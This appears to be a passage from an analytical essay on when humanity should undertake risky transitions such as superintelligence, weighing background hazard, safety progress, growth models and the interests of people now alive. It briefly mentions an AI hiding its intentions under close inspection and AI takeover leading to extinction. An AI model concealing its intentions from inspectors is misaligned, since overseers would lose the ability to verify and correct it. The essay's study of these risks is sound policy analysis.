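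A long pause for reflection may also make people's thinking worse. According to *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, people who misunderstood the world have historically suffered for it in war, trade and engineering, and a society without growth or competition would lose those checks. Ideas might then spread because they were flattering or useful in fights over resources. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* suggests a partial substitute, which is to have varied societies with fairly free migration between them, so that people could show which ones they preferred by moving. The post replies that a society can be pleasant to live in because it lives off its neighbors. It also assumes that the long reflection would restrict growth quite harshly, but acknowledges that this is not entirely clear from MacAskill's account.

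### When to stop waiting

Suppose humanity intends to make a dangerous transition and wants the best chance of surviving it. In 2021, Damon Binder worked out a rule for when to make the transition, with superintelligent AI as the main example. As in the example of the one-time 10% risk, the background hazard h is constant and a successful transition ends all later risk. But his model adds safety work, which lowers the transition risk r at a steady proportional rate k. If k is 10% a year, a 10% risk falls to about 9% after one year, and a 1% risk falls to about 0.9%.

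The chance of surviving both a wait of t years and the transition is, as before,

P = exp(−ht) × (1 − r)

Waiting slightly longer changes this chance at the rate

dP/dt = exp(−ht) × [kr − h(1 − r)]

The first term in the brackets, kr, is the yearly fall in the transition risk. The second, h(1 − r), is the yearly chance that some other catastrophe kills a humanity that would have come through the transition. Waiting helps as long as the first is larger. The best moment comes when they are equal, which gives

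r = h / (h + k)

If safety work reduces the transition risk at a rate (k) of 10% a year and the background hazard (h) is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the transition risk has fallen to about 1%. If h is 1%, it should go ahead when the risk reaches about 9%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so safety work that is ten times slower raises it as much as a background hazard that is ten times higher.

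The table applies the rule to two starting points, with k at 10% throughout.

| Transition risk today | Background hazard per year | Best wait | Transition risk at that point | Overall chance of success | Chance of success if humanity goes today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 23 years | 1% | 96.7% | 90% |
| 10% | 1% | 1 year | 9% | 90.0% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 39 years | 1% | 95.2% | 50% |
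| 50% | 1% | 17 years | 9% | 76.7% | 50% |

For a technology that carries a 10% risk today, the value of waiting depends almost entirely on the background hazard. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting 23 years removes about two thirds of the total risk. At 1%, waiting gains practically nothing, and above about 1.1% it is best to proceed immediately. For a technology that carries a 50% risk, a long wait is worthwhile at both 0.1% and 1%.

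The most doubtful assumption is that r falls steadily, because whether safety improves during a pause depends on the technology and on how people use the time. But however r changes over time, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the transition risk by more than h(1 − r). Someone who looks only one year ahead could still stop waiting too soon, just before a breakthrough that would have justified a longer wait.

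Any constant background hazard makes a catastrophe certain eventually, so even a very risky transition offers a better chance of survival than waiting forever. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 4,600 years is about 1%, the same as the chance of surviving a transition with a 99% risk. This is a reason to attempt the transition at some point, unless the background hazard itself keeps falling toward zero, but not a reason to attempt it today, because the transition's risk may fall a great deal first.

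Some of those who could make the transition would use a higher value of h than humanity's. A government threatened by nuclear war might put the yearly risk of its own destruction at close to 1%, even in fairly peaceful times. It would then go ahead once the transition risk fell to 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1%. Starting from a 50% transition risk, that government would move after 17 years instead of 39, and humanity's chance of success would be about 89% instead of 95%. A company afraid of bankruptcy or of a rival could be even less patient.

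This also means that publishing a safety technique could backfire. If the technique cut the transition risk from 12% to 8%, humanity should still wait, but the government in the example would go ahead at once. This does harm only if something would otherwise have held that government back until the risk fell below 8%. If the government would have gone ahead at 9% anyway, the technique makes everyone slightly safer.

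### What would end a halt on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the starkest case for waiting in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that superintelligence built with methods and understanding like today's would cause human extinction, so they want a worldwide ban on frontier AI development. But in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say it can't, because researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or someone would evade the ban. They also don't want the ban to be permanent, because they hope humanity's descendants will explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be.

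Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to spend the halt making people smarter. Scientists usually learn by trying, failing and correcting themselves, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that a first failure with superintelligence would leave nobody to make the correction. They also think that today's researchers, like alchemists, cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely seems to work. On their view, r in the timing rule is close to 100% and k may be close to zero, so time alone would do little good. Smarter researchers would raise k. *Why would making humans smarter help?* suggests using biotechnology to produce researchers a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. These researchers would notice their own rationalizations and would not expect a clever idea to work unless it did. A large number of them would then need years or decades to solve the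 alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals safe for people.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they are very uncertain whether this would work, and they want humanity to explore other routes too. They also take seriously the worry that a team of enhanced researchers might seize power. People that clever could also speed up other dangerous research, which would raise the background hazard along with k.

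The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, has published a draft treaty with different conditions for lifting the restrictions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest that governments might lift them once alignment research had a years-long record of solving its problems and experts agreed on which methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the technology cautiously. National leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

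This could take decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also fall short. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would prepare for a long halt that leaders could later shorten. They reject the idea that early AI systems could soon do the alignment research, because systems capable of it might already be dangerous. But they concede that leaders may one day have to choose between ending the treaty to build superintelligence themselves and letting a secret project build it first. The chance of such a project is part of the background hazard during the halt, and it could rise as AI becomes cheaper to build.

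A much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence has attracted far more support. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, organized it in October 2025. According to the institute's announcement, the ban would last until there is firm public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the statement. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the supporters.

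The second condition concerns the right to decide more than the size of the risk. Even if every expert thought superintelligence was safe, the ban would stay until the public agreed to the technology. The timing rule leaves out public consent because its only aim is survival. But many people would think it wrong to impose even a 1% risk of extinction on a public that had refused it.

The first condition is hard to apply because the statement does not define "broad" or "safely". *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warned in 2023 that if companies had to prove their systems safe, they might not manage it for decades or even centuries, since an AI could hide its intentions under close inspection. Consensus is an easier test than proof, but scientists could still reasonably hold out for a much lower risk than the timing rule would recommend. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and falls at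 10% a year, and scientists agree only when it reaches 0.01%. The halt would then last 69 years instead of 23. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the overall chance of success would be about 93%, which is below the best available 96.7% but above the 90% chance from going ahead today. At a hazard of 1% a year, it would be about 50%, far worse than going ahead today.

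## The case that stagnation is the greater danger

The background hazard keeps adding up while humanity waits, so a long enough halt becomes more dangerous than continuing. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a general case for growth on this fact, writing in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." His first model appeared in a 2019 draft that became a working paper in 2020. In 2024 he and the economist Philip Trammell replaced it with a simpler model, which they revised in December 2025. Both models concern technology as a whole, not a halt to any one technology.

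### Moving faster along the same path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with state risk alone. The hazard rate depends on the level of technology and on nothing else. A given level may combine dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, with protective ones, such as making vaccines quickly, and the hazard rate is the net result. Technology passes through the same levels in the same order however fast it moves, so speed changes only how long humanity spends at each. Cumulative risk is then

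X = ∫ h(A) / s(A) dA

where h(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and s(A) is the speed at which technology passes through that level. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level and therefore halves the total risk.

Suppose that technology still has three dangerous stages ahead, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.05% a year, and that the world is safe afterward. If each stage lasts a century, humanity's chance of survival is about 64%. If each lasts fifty years, the chance is about 80%. But the faster path would look worse at first, with an 18% risk of catastrophe in the first century instead of 9.5%, because it reaches the second stage sooner. In Aschenbrenner's 2019 simulation, someone could watch the hazard rate for hundreds of years and still wrongly conclude that faster growth had made humanity less likely to survive.

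Stopping for good at any of the three stages would make an eventual catastrophe certain. Going backward would not help much either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would largely have to relive the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century. After enough repetitions, a catastrophe would presumably happen.

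This certainty depends on the hazard rate staying above some fixed level forever. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* warns that society would keep changing even if technology did not. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks stagnation is automatically safe, but it also weakens the claim that stagnation must be fatal. Even without new inventions, governments could dismantle or enlarge their nuclear arsenals, so the hazard rate could fall or rise.

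If technology never becomes safe enough, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. A temporary acceleration does not change this, but a permanent one might shorten the dangerous stages enough to make survival possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that, in this simple setting, acceleration can raise the chance of survival and cannot lower it.

That is true of surviving indefinitely, but people also care how long a doomed civilization lasts. It may last much longer if it approaches dangerous technology slowly, and in their slides Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down. In the discussion under Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Benjamin Todd asked whether humanity might have tens of millions of years ahead of it even if extinction was inevitable. Aschenbrenner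 replied that worlds in which humanity survives for a very long time are far more valuable, but that he wanted to think more about cases like Todd's.

### Why richer societies might become safer

The argument so far has not explained why the hazard rate would ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate may therefore rise while society is fairly poor and fall once it is rich. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar one in models of pollution.

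If existential risk follows such a curve, humanity may be living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". In such a period, the risk is high but will become very low if humanity survives.

In Aschenbrenner's 2019 model, people work either on consumption or on safety, which includes everything from nuclear treaties to laboratory protection. The hazard rate is

h = c × C^ε / H^β

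where C is total consumption, H is total safety output, and c is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety lowers it. If β is larger, growth makes the world safer even when the share of people working on safety never changes. If ε is somewhat larger, a fixed share leads to disaster, but a society that keeps moving people into safety work may survive. If ε is much larger, nothing that society does can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

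Aschenbrenner thought the middle case was most likely, because risk seems to have risen over the past century even though people began to spend more on safety. He admitted that the evidence was sparse and found the hopeless case "surprisingly possible".

He then simulated the middle case. Population growth drives economic growth in this model, so he doubled the population growth rate from 1% to 2% a year for thirty years. The long-run chance of survival rose from 19.3% to 20.8%, because people became rich enough sooner to care about safety.

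A temporary boom had the opposite effect. When forty years of 2% population growth were followed by forty years of none, output ended up where it would have been anyway, and the chance of survival fell by about 0.17 percentage points. People had spent longer at a high level of dangerous production without becoming permanently richer. By the same reasoning, a slump followed by a full recovery raised the chance of survival. So even in this model, a general pause can reduce risk if it comes while the hazard rate is rising and technology later catches up with its old path, but it increases risk if technology never catches up.

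### The 65% example

The 2024 model has no separate safety sector. Society chooses a share x of its potential consumption A to enjoy, and it gives up the rest through safety spending or bans on risky production. Actual consumption is A × x, and the hazard rate is

h = c × A^α × x^β

where α now measures how strongly technology raises the hazard rate, and β how strongly it responds to x.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard rate doubles too. If society also halves x, consumption stays where it was and the hazard rate falls to half its original level, since 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. A planner divides the gains from technology between consumption and safety. The planner discounts future well-being by 2% a year, so the result does not rely on special concern for distant generations.

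The argument depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. At the simulation's value of 1.5, doubling consumption makes a further unit worth only about 35% as much as before. In this model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that support a value above 1.

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and uses a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year for today. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is then about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, humanity would skip a decade in which the hazard rate would have risen from 0.1% to 0.12%, which would remove about 0.011 of cumulative risk. This would multiply the chance of survival by 1.011, raising it by about 0.7 percentage points.

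A pause in all technology would lower the 65% by a similarly small amount. Ten years at 0.1% a year would reduce it by about 0.65 points if those years were never made up. The pause would offset this loss if it removed more than about one percentage point of transition risk. These numbers give much less reason to fear a ten-year pause than a permanent stop, although Aschenbrenner wrote in 2019 that even short-term stagnation should frighten anyone who cares about the long-term future.

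Very slow technological growth can be as fatal as none. With the simulation's parameter values, humanity would have no chance of surviving indefinitely if technology grew only in proportion to the fourth power of time. Technology would grow forever, but people would not become rich fast enough for the hazard rate to fall as quickly as survival requires.

The wealth effect can also support caution about growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes models in which a society that is getting richer accepts slower growth for a better chance of survival. The paper treats these models as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal, but notes that Aschenbrenner's model can favor acceleration.

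### When the danger comes from the experiments

The case for speed is weaker if the danger comes from developing technologies rather than having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this transition risk with an exponent ζ (zeta), which measures how the hazard rate responds to the speed of development. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to reach any given level of technology.

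| Value of ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Time taken | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | Half | 0.7 times as high |
| 1 | Twice as high | Half | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Half | Twice as high |

Whether slowing down reduces the risk depends on whether running two experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after the other. If each experiment's chance of destroying humanity doesn't depend on what else is going on, ζ is 1 and speed makes no difference. The economist Charles Jones's models imply this value. But if accidents in different laboratories could overwhelm the same emergency services, running the experiments together would be more dangerous, and slowing down would help.

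Complete stagnation is the safest course when all risk is transitional, because it prevents later experiments. Suppose five experiments lie ahead, each with a 1% risk. Their combined risk is about 4.9%, whether scientists finish them in five years or in fifty. Stopping after two would limit the combined risk to about 2%.

Speed looks better again if a planner responds well to risk, because faster development increases the danger at each moment and so justifies more safety spending. In the simulation, a brief acceleration would then become harmful at a ζ of 5 instead of 1. But the threshold stays at 1 until the planner starts to sacrifice consumption for safety, which is still about 25 years away in the simulation.

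The result also depends on whether experiments can share a safety measure. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can guard against many biological experiments at once, so it is cheaper per experiment when more of them are under way. Every laboratory needs its own protective equipment, however. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula exaggerates the advantage of shared measures, and that they have not studied transition risk thoroughly.

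In the discussion under Aschenbrenner's post, a commenter named riceissa estimated how much risk would remain if technology stopped. Starting from Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 19% risk from human causes over the next century, riceissa removed the risks that depend on new technology and was left with between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell answered that most of Ord's 19% comes from developments expected later in the century. If today's hazard rate is, say, 1% per century, he guessed that most of it comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, so stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8%.

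Trammell is right that a halt would do little to reduce the current risk, but its main benefit would be avoiding the higher risk to come, and there his numbers support riceissa's argument. If going ahead meant a 19% risk followed by complete safety, stagnation at 0.8% per century would take about 2,600 years to accumulate the same risk. At the simulation's 0.1% a year, it would take about 210 years. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* made the same point by describing a "risk mountain". If humanity is near the bottom and the peak is very high, stagnation might be better than the climb. That may well be true for someone concerned with the next few centuries, but not over an unlimited future.

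### The speed that minimizes risk

Real technology probably involves both kinds of risk, so in the December 2025 revision Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate minimizes total risk. They find that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". When growth is below that rate, speeding it up increases consumption and reduces cumulative risk.

According to a passage from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the best growth rate may be finite if the transition hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. But the best rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

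A simple example, with numbers of its own, shows why. Let g be the speed of technology as a multiple of today's, a the state hazard per year, and b the transition hazard per year at today's speed. Suppose that doubling the speed quadruples the transition hazard. Crossing a fixed stretch of technology takes an amount of time proportional to 1/g, so the total risk is proportional to

(a + b × g²) / g = a/g + b × g

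Total risk is smallest when g = √(a/b), where g is humanity's speed relative to today's, a is the state hazard and b is the transition hazard. If the two hazards are equal at present, today's speed is the safest. If the state hazard is four times the transition hazard, the safest speed is twice today's. If the transition hazard is nine times the state hazard, the safest speed is a third of today's, and slowing to it would cut total risk by 40%.

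If the best speed is above zero, permanent stagnation is ruled out, but a drastic slowdown is not. Whether technology now moves too fast or too slowly depends on the relative size of the two hazards, which nobody has measured. The example also assumes that humanity must cross the whole stretch. If humanity could stop partway in a nearly safe condition, stopping might be better for a very long time.

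### Whether governments would buy enough safety

Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, objects to treating safety policy as if a single planner chose it for the whole world. In a comment quoted under Aschenbrenner's post, he called this "assuming away approximately all of the problem". Such a planner would build no nuclear weapons, since nobody else could threaten the world with them. After earlier coronaviruses such as SARS, the planner would also have invested enough in surveillance and protective equipment to stop COVID-19.

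Actual governments bear the full cost of their safety measures but receive only part of the benefit. Politicians also care about their own terms in office, and each voter is only a tiny share of the people at risk. Aschenbrenner recognized part of this problem in his draft, where he wrote that governments probably provide too little safety because it is a global public good, which people enjoy whether or not they pay for it. He still considered the planner's choice a rough guide, because he thought institutions would probably aim at it over the very long run.

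The simulation can be adapted to estimate how much poor coordination might reduce the chance of survival. Suppose that twenty equal countries set their own safety policies, and each counts only the benefit to its own people. In a rough calculation with the simulation's other values, they begin to sacrifice consumption more than a century later than a single planner would. The hazard rate peaks at about 1.6% a year, and the chance of survival drops from 65% to about 2%. A ten-year leap forward still helps, but only by about 0.02 percentage points. On these assumptions, better coordination improves the chance of survival far more than faster growth does. Trammell had suggested this kind of comparison as an extension of the 2019 draft.

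Underspending alone therefore doesn't reverse the argument for speed. Shulman's point about rivalry is a stronger objection. A government that fears conquest may pay for dangerous technology however rich its people are, and greater wealth could let it buy larger arsenals. The hazard rate might then never fall, and moving quickly would not bring the expected benefit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or overturn their result, and they cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments fall far short of the best policy even by conventional standards. But they reply that slowing technology reduces cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that wealth would bring. This fairly states what a critic has to show about state risk, but it leaves open whether present failures are that severe.

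They also do not oppose regulation. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. They distance themselves from the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, which one might read as a claim that society should never sacrifice much consumption for safety.

### Whether everything speeds up together

The basic argument also requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology speeds up but safety measures don't, and the chance of survival falls to zero.

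Even growth that looks general might not be balanced. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and gains more from extra computing power. The commenter riceissa put this argument to Aschenbrenner. If it is right, a richer world with more researchers and computers would help unsafe AI more than safe AI. Wei Dai had similarly argued that safe AI is harder to build and receives less effort, so slower growth would leave more time to correct the imbalance.

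Another commenter, Alex HT, replied that safety depends on the resources people devote to it, and that extra years do not guarantee more resources. A poor and reckless society might waste the time, while a richer one might do more safety work before the critical moment. This is a good objection to counting years alone, but we cannot tell from a general growth model which kind of work would benefit more.

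### Whether the time of perils will end

David Thorstad argues that high existential risk can weaken the case for reducing it, but this argument does not hold if the risk will soon fall and stay low. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he therefore examined whether people who believe the risk is high have good reason to expect it to fall.

According to Harris's summary, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's curve the best argument that risk will fall. But he objects that Aschenbrenner made risk depend on consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. A society might consume less and spend heavily on safety while its scientists kept making dangerous discoveries.

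Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this criticism. The hazard rate now rises with technology itself, and in the transition version it can also rise with the speed of development. The curve still appears if policy responds strongly enough. This answers the objection to the earlier formula, but a more basic doubt remains about whether society will always be able to buy enough safety.

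In the newer model, β must be larger than α, so a society could always lower the hazard rate by holding consumption steady and spending all its gains from new technology on safety. If each advance created more danger than those gains could remove, a catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization. They chose the values of α and β partly to make the illustration clear, so the peak about 25 years from now is not a forecast. After the peak, their formulas imply that the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, and at that rate it would take more than 170 years to halve.

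The exponents may also change. Much more effective safety technology, or a switch to less dangerous kinds of consumption, would make the outlook better than past experience suggests. A new weapon that was easy to make and hard to defend against would make it worse. The model makes a time of perils more plausible because it derives one from ordinary preferences, without many predictions about particular inventions, but it cannot show that safety technology will be enough to offset new dangers.

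Advanced AI fits a smooth curve particularly badly. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider outcomes ranging from human extinction after an AI takeover to unprecedented growth and abundance. The curves in Aschenbrenner's draft extend over many centuries, and riceissa observed that faster growth appears to raise the risk during the first hundred years. Alex HT replied that much faster growth could compress the whole curve into decades, but conceded that the long-term benefits would never arrive if an AI catastrophe came first.

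## The case for moving soon for the sake of people now alive

A fifty-year pause might do little harm to humanity as a whole, but most people now over forty would die during it. Those deaths are the main drawback of waiting on a person-affecting view, but they matter much less than reducing the chance of extinction on an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses the person-affecting view to work out when to launch superintelligent AI. He leaves the impersonal view, on which he based his 2003 argument for patience, to later work.

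Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day and can expect to live only a few more months. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with safe goals could cure all diseases and reverse aging. He rejects some critics' comparison of building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play are safe, whereas people would still die if they declined to build superintelligence.

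He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone then lengthens expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, it would be 33%.

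### How long to wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful question is how long to wait while safety work continues. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one. If remaining life expectancy is 40 years at the pre-launch death rate and 1,400 years at the post-launch rate, m₀ is 2.5% and m₁ is about 0.07%. As in Damon Binder's timing rule, r is the transition risk at the time of launch, and k is the rate at which safety work lowers it.

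Waiting another year has three effects on a living person's expected years of life:

- The transition risk falls by kr. Success is worth 1/m₁ years, so this adds kr/m₁.
- The person lives through the year of waiting, which adds 1.
- The person may die during the year and miss the launch, which subtracts m₀(1 − r)/m₁.

The best moment to launch comes when the gains equal the loss. Multiplying everything by m₁ gives kr + m₁ = m₀(1 − r), or

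r = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Since m₁ is tiny, this is almost Binder's rule, r = h/(h + k), with a person's own yearly chance of dying in place of the background hazard h. A 2.5% yearly chance of dying is 25 times a background hazard of 0.1%.

Suppose the transition risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, which makes k about 0.105. Bostrom's formula then says to launch after about 9 years, when the risk is about 19%. Binder's rule, with a background hazard of 0.1%, says to wait about 38 years, until the risk is about 1%. (The earlier table gave 39 years because it used a k of exactly 0.1.)

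| Launch date | Transition risk | Chance that a person now alive lives to see a successful launch | Expected remaining life of people now alive | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| In 9 years | 19% | 64% | 910 years | 81% |
| In 38 years | 1% | 39% | 565 years | 95% |

Waiting 38 years instead of 9 greatly improves humanity's chance of survival, but by then about 60% of the people now alive would have died of ordinary causes. On average, waiting that long would be worse for people now alive than launching today at a 50% risk. If the risk today were only 10%, launching immediately would be best under Bostrom's formula, while Binder's rule would still require waiting more than 20 years.

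Long waits are best only when the risk starts very high and safety work is slow but still useful, so faster safety progress does not always mean a longer wait. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% of its value each year, the best wait is about 31 years. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, waiting gains so little that an immediate launch is best, but if it falls by half each year, about 4 years is enough.

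Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% probably makes these waits too short. He gets it by dividing one by 40 years of remaining life, which assumes that people of all ages are equally likely to die in a given year. The actual rate is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, based on 170,000 deaths a day. Using that rate raises the best wait in the example from 9 years to about 20 and lowers the risk at launch to about 6%. The best wait for people now alive is somewhere between the two, because their death rate would rise as they aged.

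### Discounting, risk aversion and priority to the worse off

Bostrom then adds other features of people's preferences to the model. The table applies his formulas to the same example, a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19% |
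| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after success twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Moderate risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting favors a later launch here because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future and count for little, while the next few decades keep most of their value. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting favors an earlier launch, because delay postpones the better life. The better that life would be, the shorter the wait, but in the example even an unlimited improvement would leave a wait of about 3.6 years, since people would still want to be reasonably sure of surviving the launch.

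Risk aversion here means that each additional year of life is worth less than the one before. Bostrom observes that few people would bet on a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Using estimates from health economics, he finds that risk aversion lengthens the wait only moderately. In the simple choice between launching now and never launching, the same degree of risk aversion lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%.

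People differ widely from these averages. In the same example, counting only years of life, someone with 10 years left would want to launch almost immediately, at a risk of about 48%. Someone with 60 years left would wait about 13 years, until the risk had fallen to about 13%. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore argues that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, should usually want an earlier launch. He adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though they are younger.

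The conclusion reverses if a life of about seventy years is complete and further years add little. The old would then have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose the normal lifespan they expect. Bostrom thinks the idea of a complete life confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining years, but little evidence of whether they would risk everyone's life for a thousand more.

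Medical progress without superintelligence would weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. It might then be best to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most people now alive could expect to live that long. He treats this as a variation on his main case and does not estimate its likelihood, although how much people now alive would lose by waiting depends directly on it. His advice to move quickly and then pause briefly comes from a version of the model in which safety work speeds up once a system is ready to launch.

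### How much risk higher living standards would justify

Longer life accounts for most of the benefit in Bostrom's calculation. Charles Jones started with higher consumption, the benefit economists usually study, and found that it often justifies very little risk. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he argued that concern for safety can make it best for consumption to grow much more slowly than it could, or to stop growing.

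In a working version of that paper, Jones (2013) used Russian roulette as a model of research. Each new idea probably raises consumption by a fraction g, but has a small probability π of killing the person who benefits. Research is worthwhile as long as

g > π / (1 − π) × v

where v is the value of a period of life, measured as a multiple of what a person consumes in that period. Jones later put v at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If research raises consumption by 2%, the highest acceptable risk of death is then about 0.33%.

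This limit falls as people get richer, at a rate that depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2, doubling consumption raises v from 6 to 13 and lowers the acceptable risk to about 0.15%. If γ is 1 or more, people eventually become rich enough that even a tiny risk of death is not worth taking, and research stops. In Jones's more realistic model, where some research saves lives, concern for safety slows consumption growth, for example from 4% to 1% a year, but never stops it.

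Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should continue developing AI and when they should stop. His first calculation, in the 2023 working version, assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, they should not start at all at either value of γ.

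Jones's second calculation is closer to Bostrom's. Here he assumes that AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start, and he works out the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | AI makes consumption unlimited at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

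When γ is above 1, consumption can provide only a limited amount of well-being. People in rich countries are already fairly close to that limit, so even unlimited wealth would add little and would not justify much risk. In the model, the benefit of lower mortality has no such limit. In slides from 2025, Jones explained that only the total risk of death matters to a person, because "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I."

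The evidence on γ is mixed, but much of it suggests that γ is above 1. Jones cites two studies in which the value people put on life rose about twice as fast as their incomes, which suggests a γ of around 2. A review of many studies found that this value rose more slowly than income. Growiec and Prettner find that, with a realistic level of risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to develop AI that could do every job better than people. They reach the opposite conclusion only if well-being can rise without limit.

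So Jones and Bostrom disagree less than the figures of 2% and 97% suggest. Halving mortality in Jones's model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Under Bostrom's simple test, a risk of up to 50% is acceptable for doubling remaining life. Jones's limit is 25–30% at realistic values of γ, mainly because he discounts later years. Bostrom's 97% limit assumes that success would multiply remaining life by 35. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but only modest medical progress should therefore accept a risk far below 97%.

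Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts people who will be born later. When he discounts the future very little, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption alone falls below 1% at a γ of 3. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, partly because he holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%. But Jones compares AI now with no AI, and people who care about the distant future could get the same longer lives at less risk by waiting. He agrees that delaying may be best as long as the risk can still fall. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* lets a pause improve safety. In August 2025, the correction of an error in the original code revealed cases in which pausing was best.

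### Leaving out future people

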